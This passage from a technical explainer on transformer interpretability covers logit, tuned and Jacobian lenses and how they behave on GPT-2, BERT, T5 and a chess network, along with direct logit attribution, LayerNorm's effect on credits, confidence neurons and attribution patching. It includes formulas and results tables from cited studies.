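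Changes to the residual path affect what a researcher has to replace in an intervention. In GPT-2, replacing the residual stream at every position after layer 6 determines everything afterwards, because later layers have no other source of information. In an mHC model, the same experiment has to replace all four streams. With attention residuals, a later sublayer can still draw on the original output of layer 2, so the researcher has to replace every stored source to remove the old information. The block version leaves fewer sources to replace. The Kimi Team's 48-billion-parameter model has 54 sublayers but only ten sources (nine blocks and the embedding) at the end.

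## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

GPT-2 makes its prediction from the residual stream after the last layer, but the stream has the same 768 dimensions after every layer. The logit lens, which a blogger introduced in 2020, takes advantage of this. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier layer, say the sixth of twelve, and produces the words the model would predict if it stopped there. With $h_\ell$ for the stream at one position after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ for the unembedding, the logits are

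$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

The words predicted from an intermediate layer are meaningful only if the output head works on that layer's vectors, which depends largely on where the model normalises. Interpreting the words also requires knowing what the head was trained to predict, which depends on whether the model is an encoder or a decoder.

### Why the lens suits GPT-2

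If $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream, GPT-2's real logits are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell+\sum_{k>\ell}F_k\Big)W_U$$

The logit lens therefore amounts to setting the later layers' additions to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The output head normally reads a sum that includes the intermediate vector unchanged, and the final LayerNorm corrects for the difference in length between the vector and the full sum.

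*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) includes an example in which GPT-2 is given the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". Applying the logit lens to the residual stream gives "Tokyo" a probability below 1% before one attention block and 25% after it.

Belrose's team also tested how much a pre-norm decoder depends on any single layer by removing the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time. Removing the first layer seriously damaged the model's performance, but removing any other layer barely changed its perplexity. This makes the lens more plausible, though removing one layer is a milder change than applying the lens, which skips all the remaining layers at once.

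### Where it fails in other decoders

The lens can fail even on pre-norm models. On a sample text, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable words from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. An extended version of the lens, which skips every remaining layer except the last, helped only partly. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers, which gives no information about the next word.

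The lens can also systematically favour some words. To measure this, the team averaged the lens's and the final layer's predicted probabilities over a large body of text and compared the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. At four bits, the lens gave words, on a weighted average, about a sixteenth of the probability the final layer gave them. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, was 0.0068 bits.

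Applying the output head directly to an intermediate layer is unreliable partly because it treats the later layers' contribution as zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector to every token, the head comes to depend on that vector, and leaving it out gives the head an input unlike those it was trained on. The other cause is drift, meaning that the model represents the same information along different directions at different depths. A few dimensions with extreme values make drift worse. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the residual stream from that layer on.

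### Learning a map for each layer

The tuned lens corrects both faults with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

The vector approximates the average contribution of the layers after $\ell$, and the matrix maps the directions used at layer $\ell$ to those used at the final layer. The model stays frozen during training. The matrix starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. Training then minimises the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones, over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. For GPT-2 small, each matrix has about 590,000 entries, whereas a new unembedding for each layer would need 39 million per layer.

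Belrose and colleagues trained lenses for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. These lenses had much lower perplexity than the logit lens on every model, and much less bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B. A lens trained for one layer performed only modestly worse on nearby layers, which suggests that the drift between layers is gradual.

A learned map might use information that the model itself ignores. To check for this, the team found the directions in the stream that most affected the tuned lens, erased each one from the model by fixing it at its average value, and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

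A lens trained to reproduce the final answer learns to remove disagreement between an early layer and the last one, and that disagreement may be what a researcher is looking for. Katz and Belinkov kept the plain logit lens for this reason. They also wanted to read single attention heads, and a map trained on the stream between layers does not apply to those.

### The normalisations that a post-norm vector has not met

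Belrose and colleagues say that both lenses are designed mainly for pre-norm models, and they left OPT-350M out of their plots because it is post-norm. BERT-base is also post-norm. After layer 6, it has twelve sublayers left, each ending with a LayerNorm on the stream itself. If those sublayers added nothing, the vector would still go through twelve normalisations before reaching the output head, whereas in GPT-2 it would arrive there unchanged.

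The division in each LayerNorm does little harm here, since it rescales all 768 entries alike and the next normalisation undoes any change of scale. The learned gains and biases do more harm because their effects accumulate. If one entry has a gain of 0.9 at all twelve steps and another has 1.1, the first ends up at 0.28 times its size and the second at 3.14 times, so their ratio changes by a factor of eleven. BERT's output head, applied directly to layer 6, therefore receives a vector with entries in the wrong proportions. This error can't be detected from the vector's length, because BERT has already normalised it.

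Sandmann and colleagues needed a lens for Leela, the post-norm chess network. They set the output of every later sublayer to zero but kept the later normalisations, so that the vector goes through

$$h\;\leftarrow\;\gamma_k\odot\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

once for each normalisation $k$ that remains, and then enters the network's own output head. The mean and standard deviation come from the shortened computation, not from the full run. The later biases go, because they are constants that skipped layers would have added. This last choice hardly matters: keeping them changed the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Leela's head uses all 64 squares to choose a move, so the lens has to process all 64 vectors together.

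Chess offers a check that language does not, because the researchers could have the intermediate layers play each other. They held a tournament between the moves read from the input, from each layer and from the full network. With every player choosing its top move, the Elo rating rose at every step:

| Read from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before the first layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
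| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Full network | 2,268 |

Ratings from games on the chess site Lichess and success on 10,000 puzzles followed a similar course. Play would be unlikely to improve at each successive layer if the vectors were unreadable. But the extension repairs only the missing normalisations. It has no learned parameters, so it doesn't correct drift or the missing average contributions. The extension doesn't depend on chess, and the same steps would fit BERT's layers, which have the same form except that they lack the constant that multiplies the old stream.

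### Intermediate predictions in BERT

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) compared direct reading, which passes an intermediate vector unchanged to the output head, with a learned linear shortcut in the 24-layer BERT-large and the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. To learn the shortcut, they ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through each model and used linear regression to fit a matrix from each layer's vectors to the final ones. For BERT, they replaced one random token per sentence with the mask token and used only the vector at that position.

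In BERT's first ten layers, direct reading almost never produced a word that the full model also ranked highly. The linear shortcut did so in 8 to 52% of cases, depending on the layer and on whether the word had to match the model's first choice or only fall within its top five or ten. The shortcut also did better in GPT-2 XL, where it led by more than 20 percentage points on first-choice matches until layer 44, but direct reading did not fail almost completely as it had in BERT.

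One test sentence was "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", followed by the mask token. The full model's top guesses were months, such as "september" and "november". At layer 12, the linear shortcut gave the years "2009" and "2008", while direct reading gave "cyclist" and "emergencies". The researchers judged the top five words from every layer on 50 sentences and found that 85.4% of the shortcut's words fitted the context, compared with 52.8% for direct reading.

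Post-norm may not be the only cause, because BERT and GPT-2 also start from different inputs. Every mask token has the same word embedding, so BERT's early layers have to gather everything about the missing word from its neighbours. GPT-2 starts from the current word, which is often a good clue to the next one. Even a perfect lens might therefore find less in BERT's early layers. However, the shortcut's top prediction matched the model's in more than 25% of cases from layer 3 onwards, so those layers already held information that BERT's head failed to read. A learned matrix can compensate for the accumulated gains, but also for drift and the average effect of the skipped layers. Applying the Leela method to BERT would show how much of the improvement comes from the gains alone.

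An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) also applied BERT's output head directly to every layer, but on ordinary text with no masked words. In most of the models tested, the head reproduced more than 80% of the input tokens from the intermediate layers. For the sentence "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", it reproduced nearly every word as early as layer 2 of BERT-base.

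The two results are compatible because they concern different positions. At an ordinary position, the correct answer is usually the word already there, so the head only has to recognise an embedding that has survived. At a mask token, the model still has to infer the word. Kao and colleagues doubted that residual connections and LayerNorm alone could explain the high accuracy, because BERT-large has both and its accuracy was far lower, especially in early layers. Yom Din's main BERT results come from a model of that size, although smaller models showed the same trend.

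### What the words mean in each model

BERT repeats its input because it was also trained to predict the original word at some unmasked positions, where the token was either left unchanged or replaced at random. A word that fits its context is much more likely to be unchanged, so repeating it is the best guess. A lens that returns the input word has failed in OPT-125M, but BERT's head was trained to give that output at unmasked positions.

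| Model and position | What the head learned to produce | How to take an intermediate reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any token | The next token | A guess at the next token |
| BERT, mask token | The missing word | A guess based on both sides of the gap |
| BERT, ordinary token | The original word at that position | Mostly a measure of how well the input word survives |
| T5 decoder | The next token of the output text | A guess at the next output token, which may be a placeholder |
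| T5 encoder | Nothing | No direct reading |

To find the layer at which BERT can predict the word "party" in our example sentence, a researcher has to mask that word. Otherwise, even the earliest layers would probably yield "party" because it is in the input, and the result would be useless. But masking the word also changes the computation at every other position, because they can all attend to the mask. GPT-2 needs no such change to its input, and a single run gives predictions at every position.

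Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer of BERT also requires applying the model's whole output head, not just the unembedding. Because the GELU in that head is nonlinear, the resulting logits do not split neatly into a contribution from each component, which complicates direct logit attribution.

T5's decoder is pre-norm, so it can be read like GPT-2, with its own final RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm. The original release then divides by $\sqrt{768}$, about 28, before the unembedding. Omitting this division doesn't change the ranking of the words, but it makes the probabilities far too extreme. Version 1.1 needs its own separate output matrix for the unembedding. Reading an intermediate layer of the decoder also skips the cross-attention in later layers, so a word may be missing from an early reading only because the decoder has not yet retrieved it from the encoder.

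Reading predictions from T5's encoder is harder because its final vectors go only to the decoder's cross-attention, and the model was never trained to turn them directly into words. Multiplying them by the embedding matrix does not produce predictions, even though the dimensions match. DecoderLens instead gets predictions by running the decoder on the output of an intermediate encoder layer.

### Jacobian lenses

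The newest lenses estimate what an intermediate vector does to the output instead of fitting a map to the final answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final stream at position $t'$. The lens averages this matrix over a thousand prompts and over all pairs of positions in which $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later:

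$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

All of these methods send a vector to the model's own output head, and they differ in what they do to it first.

| Lens | Vector sent to the output head | Source of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $h_\ell$ | None |
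| Post-norm extension | $h_\ell$ after the remaining normalisations | The model's own gains |
| Linear shortcut | $A_\ell h_\ell$ | Regression on the final vectors |
| Tuned lens | $A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell$ | Training on the final probabilities |
| Jacobian lens | $J_\ell h_\ell$ | Average derivatives of the later layers |

Because the average includes later positions, the lens outputs words that the vector tends, on average, to make the model say now or later. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models recognise danger, warns against reading the output as a guess at the next token. When Gurnee's team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the readings from the middle layers were "halfway", "done" and "thoughts", and they switched to the next number in the output only in the last few layers. Readings from roughly the first third of the network were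 mostly noise. *U-Space* (2026) mentions a variant, the R-Lens, that changes the backward pass to limit the build-up of errors and reads early layers more cleanly. The basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

The invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) include an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. By contrast, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a small test by a self-described beginner, reports that the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens isn't meant for recovering the next token, but it also did worse on the tokens that followed. In the main tests it was fitted on at most 150 text sequences, compared with a thousand prompts in the original work, and the logit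 lens works unusually well on GPT-2. I would conclude little more from this test than that the logit lens remains a sensible default for GPT-2.

The same post shows that much of what looked like early prediction in the logit lens was a preference for common words. Both lenses add a constant score to each word, which comes from the final LayerNorm's bias and had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Subtracting this score worsened the logit lens's median rank for the correct token at the earliest layer from 43 to 910.

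The Jacobian lens would need a new definition for BERT. The lens's restriction to later positions relies on the causal mask, which BERT lacks, so a change at "party" affects the output at every position, including earlier ones. BERT also fills all its gaps at once, so it has no obvious counterpart to what a model might output later. However, the derivatives would pass through BERT's later normalisations and so include their gains automatically.

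### Readable information and information in use

A word can be readable from a vector without affecting what the model does next. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) studied this using two-step questions in Gemma-3-4B, a pre-norm decoder with 34 layers. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The Jacobian lens finds "Texas" at the position of "Dallas", and again at the last position just before "Austin" appears there. This order suggests but does not prove that the last position works out the state and then the capital.

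Editing the vectors showed that the model used the state or country at the city's position but not at the last position, although it was readable there. Swapping the direction for "Texas" with the one for "California" at the position of "Dallas" changed the answer to "Sacramento". Across the two-step questions tested, swaps at the city's position could redirect the answer 92 to 98% of the time.

The choice of lens matters for such edits too. Zahedi and colleagues could make the model output a particular word by adding the logit lens's direction for that word at the last position, which worked from about layer 7. The Jacobian lens's direction worked there only from layer 22 to 30, depending on the task. But the Jacobian lens worked better for changing a fact that later tokens rely on. On questions about countries and their capitals, swapping the country along its directions changed the answer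 for 73% of pairs at the best layer, compared with 2% for the logit lens at the same layer.

Sandmann and colleagues found a different kind of mismatch in Leela, using puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the full network played another. In 63.4% of these cases the winning move still ranked first after the final attention block, so the last feed-forward block overturned it. The network's look-ahead was active in these positions, and pushing the residual stream away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions in a separate set, so the winning move was not an artefact of the lens. An intermediate prediction can therefore reflect real computation and still be a poor guide to the output.

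A model can also use information that a lens doesn't reveal. In Gemma, swaps along either lens's directions succeeded in at most 7% of cases on antonyms and English-to-French translation, while copying the entire vector from a prompt with the new word succeeded in 80 to 88%. The vector contained the word and the model relied on it, but the Jacobian lens mostly returned formatting tokens at those layers.

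## Crediting single components when the output is normalised

A lens decodes the whole residual stream at one depth, but researchers often want to know something narrower, such as how much a single attention head raised the logit of the word GPT-2 predicted. GPT-2's final stream is a plain sum, so each component's share of that vector is easy to record. Its contribution to a logit is harder to isolate, because the final LayerNorm divides each component's share of the stream by a number that depends on all the components.

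### Direct effects and direct logit attribution

Let $r$ be the stream after the last layer at one position, and $c$ the vector that one component added to it. The component's direct effect is the difference that subtracting $c$ makes to the logits when the final normalisation recomputes its scale:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r)\,W_U-\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r-c)\,W_U$$

All other components keep the outputs they had in the normal run, even though some of them would have reacted to the removal. Direct logit attribution approximates this effect by also keeping the scale from the normal run:

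$$\mathrm{DLA}(c)=\Big(\gamma\odot\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(r)}\Big)W_U$$

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) defines both quantities and measures how much they differ in GPT-2.

Holding the scale fixed does not change the output of the normal run, because $\sigma(r)$ is the number the model divided by in that run. As *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains, this makes LayerNorm linear, so a researcher can pass each term of the sum through it separately. The credits then add up to the logit, apart from a constant that comes from the bias $\beta$. Each credit can also be divided further, for example among the tokens a head attended to. But a credit does not reliably predict what would happen without the component, since removing $c$ changes the divisor.

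Neither quantity includes a component's effects through later components. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compares direct and total effects in the language model Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions. Among the 45 components with the largest direct effects, the total effect was only loosely correlated with the direct effect, and for the top two it was much lower than the direct effect.

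### What merges into the weights

Most of LayerNorm is linear and can disappear into the matrix that follows it. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix $C=I-\tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and applying the gain is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix. If the next step multiplies by $W$ and adds $b$, then

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)\,W+b=\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\;x\,\underbrace{C\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W}_{\text{new weights}}+\underbrace{\beta W+b}_{\text{new bias}}$$

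A researcher can replace the old weights and bias with the new ones without changing the model's output. Only the division by $\sigma(x)$ remains, and no fixed matrix can perform it because the divisor differs from token to token.

This works at all 25 normalisations in GPT-2 small because each one feeds only linear maps: the query, key and value matrices, the first feed-forward matrix, or the unembedding. The residual stream bypasses the normalisations. However, GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed words, so merging requires a separate copy for the unembedding.

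In BERT, the normalised vector goes both to the next sublayer, whose first weight matrix could absorb the gain, and to the residual path, which has no weight matrix. The gain has to stay, because removing it from the stream would change the mean and variance that the next LayerNorm computes. The bias $\beta$ can still move, since the next sublayer's own biases can supply it to both routes. To credit an attention head in layer 6 of BERT-base with part of a logit, a researcher has to freeze 14 LayerNorm divisors on the stream and another in the output head, and approximate the output head's GELU.

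In T5, only RMSNorm's gain has to be merged into the weights, which become $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W$ with no new bias. The original release also applies a fixed rescaling before the unembedding, which can be merged in the same way. The credits of the decoder's components then add up to the logit with no constant left over. Encoder components get no direct credit because they affect the logits only through cross-attention. RMSNorm still divides by a value that depends on the input, so T5's credits have the same kind of error as GPT-2's.

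### A component that dilutes the rest

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the normalisation is RMSNorm with a gain of 1, and the final vector is $(3,4)$. One component contributed $(3,0)$, and the logit of interest is the second coordinate of the normalised vector. The root mean square of the final vector is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2}\approx3.54$, so the logit is $4/3.54\approx1.13$. If we hold this scale fixed, the component's credit is $0/3.54=0$.

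Removing the component leaves $(0,4)$, whose root mean square is 2.83, and the logit rises by 0.28 to 1.41. The component had been lowering the logit without writing to the coordinate that the logit reads. It made the vector longer, so normalisation scaled everything else down more.

The table adds two other possible components of the same final vector:

| Component | Credit with fixed scale | Logit after removal | Direct effect |
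|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | 0 | 1.41 | −0.28 |
| $(0,4)$ | 1.13 | 0 | 1.13 |
| $(1.5,2)$ | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0 |

The first two components together make up the whole vector. Their credits add up to the logit, but their direct effects add up to only 0.85. The third component is half of the final vector, and attribution assigns it half of the logit. Removing it has no effect, because the normalisation rescales the remaining half to full length.

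The third case resembles something that happens often in trained models. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied what happens to the correct word's logit when they replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text. If only the final normalisation can react, with scale $S$ before the change and $S'$ after it, then

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{credit}$$

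where $\Delta\text{credit}$ is the change in the head's own fixed-scale credit. When the scale shrinks, the first term amplifies the logit that the other components had built up, which partly makes up for the loss. For $(3,0)$, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.25, and a quarter of 1.13 gives the change of 0.28.

To isolate this effect, Rushing and Nanda studied a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. This decoder runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, so only the final LayerNorm comes after the head. They replaced the head's output on the 2% of tokens where its credit was highest. The scale shrank in 90.7% of cases when the replacement was unrelated output, 98.8% when it was the head's average output, and 100% when it was zero. A likely reason is that the output of heads that favour the correct word tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. For another last-layer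 head, substituting zero sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head's credit was positive. Across whole networks, the change of scale accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a removed component. The same mechanism applies to models with RMSNorm.

### Confidence neurons

Some units in GPT-2's last feed-forward block rely on this dilution. They have unusually large output weights but barely change any logit directly. Since training penalises large weights, these units must be doing something useful. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found that they act through the final LayerNorm (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024). Researchers call them confidence neurons or entropy neurons, after the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

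About a dozen directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream have almost no influence on any logit. Confidence neurons write almost entirely along these directions. When a confidence neuron becomes more active, the residual stream vector gets longer, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and the differences between logits shrink. The softmax then spreads probability more evenly, usually without changing which token is most likely.

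The component $(3,0)$ would behave this way if the first coordinate had zero weight in every word's logit. Suppose there are two words with opposite logits. Without the component, the logits are 1.41 and −1.41, and the first word's probability is 94%. With it, the logits are 1.13 and −1.13, and the probability falls to 91%.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, first with LayerNorm free to rescale and then with its scale held constant. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six confidence neurons, and in some cases the fixed-scale effect was only a small fraction of the total effect. Stolfo's team calls the fixed-scale effect the "direct effect", but Baroni's team uses that term for the effect when the scale is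 free to change, so their figures are not comparable.

The same kind of neuron exists in Pythia and Phi-2, and in Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, which use RMSNorm. For example, when a text starts to repeat an earlier passage, a decoder tends to predict that the repetition will continue, and confidence neurons keep the probability of that prediction from getting too high. This raises the loss slightly when the prediction is right and lowers it by more when the prediction is badly wrong. Direct logit attribution would give these neurons almost no credit for this effect. BERT's output head also has a LayerNorm just before the unembedding, so units in its dense layer could play a similar role, but that is only a guess from the architecture.

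### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni's team removed the division from the model by replacing $\sigma(x)$ in each LayerNorm with a constant, the average scale at the moment of replacement, and fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model, so they replaced them one at a time, with a few training steps in between. They started with the normalisations before the feed-forward blocks, then did those feeding the queries and keys, then those feeding the values, and finally the one before the unembedding. They also added a training penalty that kept the scale similar across token positions, because the method failed on larger models without it.

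For GPT-2 small the whole process took 300 steps, or about 157 million tokens, and an hour and a half on one GPU. A control model went through the same fine-tuning with its LayerNorms in place. The table shows each model's loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, on a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without LayerNorm | Increase over original |
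|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.086 means about 9% higher perplexity. On OpenWebText, the models without LayerNorm did better than the originals, but the controls did better still. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the controls, so LayerNorm seems to help slightly even after training.

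Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences. In the original model, the average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). It was 58% in the control. Without LayerNorm it was zero, because the two formulas are identical when the scale is constant. Stolfo found no such gap for random neurons, probably because a single neuron changes the length of the residual stream vector much less than a whole head does.

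An error of 49% can still leave the overall pattern intact. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which studies how GPT-2 picks a later year to end a date range, checked its fixed-scale credits by removing components' direct contributions. The two methods gave essentially the same results, differing only in magnitude. Fixed-scale credits may therefore be good enough for finding which components favour a word, but they are a poor basis for claims such as "this head supplies 30% of the logit".

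Researchers still use logit credits on recent models. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) looks for heads that help a model answer from the meaning of a passage instead of copying a word. It projects each head's output onto the answer's unembedding vector, without the final normalisation, and compares the contribution from the relevant passage with that from the rest of the text. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut its score from 0.401 to zero, while disabling those chosen by the best method based on attention weights cut it to 0.292. But only two of the top ten heads were also in the top ten by activation patching. In this case the credits identified heads that mattered as a group, but were a weak guide to each head's individual importance.

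### What else changed in the altered models

Removing LayerNorm disabled the confidence neurons. In the original GPT-2 medium, fixing the top three at their average activation lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% while changing the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, the same intervention changed neither. The neurons kept their large weights and output directions, but increasing the residual stream's norm no longer made the logits smaller.

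The altered GPT-2 medium was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the confidence neurons does not fully explain the effects of removing LayerNorm. When the team held the top three fixed in the control version of GPT-2 small, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but its loss was still about 2% lower. In GPT-2 XL, entropy fell only slightly, from 2.396 to 2.381.

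Removing LayerNorm also shortens the first token's vector. In the original GPT-2 medium, that vector grows from a length of about 500 to about 3,600 in layer 3, close to ten times the length at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The training penalty encourages this, but the same change appeared in runs without the penalty. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell less, from 55.3% to 45.3%, so the long vector can't be the only cause of attention sinks.

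### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures a component's total effect, but it needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one gradient computation. If $M$ is the score of interest, $a$ the component's activation and $\delta$ the change that the patch would make to it, then

$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a)\;\approx\;\nabla_aM\cdot\delta$$

Unlike direct logit attribution, this includes effects through later layers and accounts for the change in scale, though only as a linear approximation. In the example with $(3,4)$, the gradient predicts that removing $(3,0)$ would raise the logit by 0.41, but the true increase is 0.28.

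LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of such errors, because scaling the residual stream vector does not change the normalised vector, so the gradient in that direction is zero however large the patch. *AtP* (2024) shows that freezing the LayerNorm scale helps when the patched vector has the same length as the original or points in a very different direction, but mostly hurts when the two vectors are close.

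Baroni's team directly tested the suspicion that LayerNorm was the main problem. If it was, attribution patching should have become more accurate without it. They used 480 prompts that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John is handing something over, so the model should answer "Mary". They patched the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small. The improvement over the control averaged −0.026 across layers (standard deviation 0.082), so there was no sign of a gain.

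Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer an explanation that fits this result. They expand the error as

$$\Delta-\nabla_aM\cdot\delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the patched activation. It reflects how the whole network after that point responds, and the curvature of the component's own activation function is a poor substitute. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66, with a correlation of only 0.04, and a correction based on the local curvature made the estimates far worse. LayerNorm, by their account, is close to linear over the range in which it normally operates.

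The second-order term costs one extra backward pass. For larger patches, Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and correct each one. Their error measure covers the five components with the largest true effects and is a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" refers to prompts like the one about Mary and John, and "facts" to completing factual statements:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
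|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

Such errors can change a component's rank. One head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. The correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual prompts, even five steps removed little of the error, so the second-order term cannot explain all of it.

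The ratio of the second-order term to the original estimate can also be used to flag estimates that may be inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of the flags were false alarms.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) later learned the errors from examples instead of deriving them, in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Each component's error tended to be in the same direction on every prompt of a task, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it. Corrections learned from a few exactly measured prompts reduced the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75 to 79% in two Qwen models.

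### Using an altered model as a stand-in

A researcher who wants exact credits could study GPT-2 without LayerNorm and apply the findings to the original. Baroni and colleagues suggest this but advise caution, because the two models' internals are similar but not identical. The credits are exact only for the altered model. A study of how GPT-2 expresses uncertainty that used the altered model would miss the confidence neurons entirely, and a study of attention to the first token would start from different vectors. Some differences come from fine-tuning alone, as the weaker confidence neurons in the fine-tuned control show, so any comparison should include the control.

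Altered models can also fail on unusual text. On the unfiltered Pile, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, but its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Three texts out of 10,000 caused nearly all of the difference in the average. They contained tokens or combinations of tokens, including tabs and form feeds, that did not occur in the fine-tuning data, and the model made extremely confident wrong predictions after them.

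The altered model is often unnecessary for measuring direct effects alone. A researcher can subtract a head's output from the original GPT-2's final residual stream, normalise again and recompute one logit, without rerunning any layer. Doing this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes very little computation. The altered model is more useful when the credits must be both exact and additive, for example when dividing a logit among thousands of feed-forward units. Researchers can then use activation patching to check whether the most important units also matter in the original model. The experiments cover only GPT-2, so it is still unclear whether normalisation could be removed as easily from BERT or T5.

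## Gradients, relevance scores and word removal

Most people who ask for an explanation want a score for each word, not for each attention head. One way to get these scores is to work backwards from the output through the network, including every normalisation step. Another is to remove words and run the model again, which requires deciding what to put in their place.

### Why gradient times input adds up to zero

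Gradient times input multiplies each number in a vector by the derivative of the output with respect to that number:

$$R(x_i)=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

If $f$ is a weighted sum of its inputs, these scores are the exact contributions and add up to the output. Normalisation breaks this. Apart from its tiny constant, it gives the same result for $x$ and for any positive multiple $cx$, so the derivative along $x$ is zero:

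$$\frac{d}{dc}\,f\big(\mathrm{Norm}(cx)\big)\Big|_{c=1}=\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=0$$

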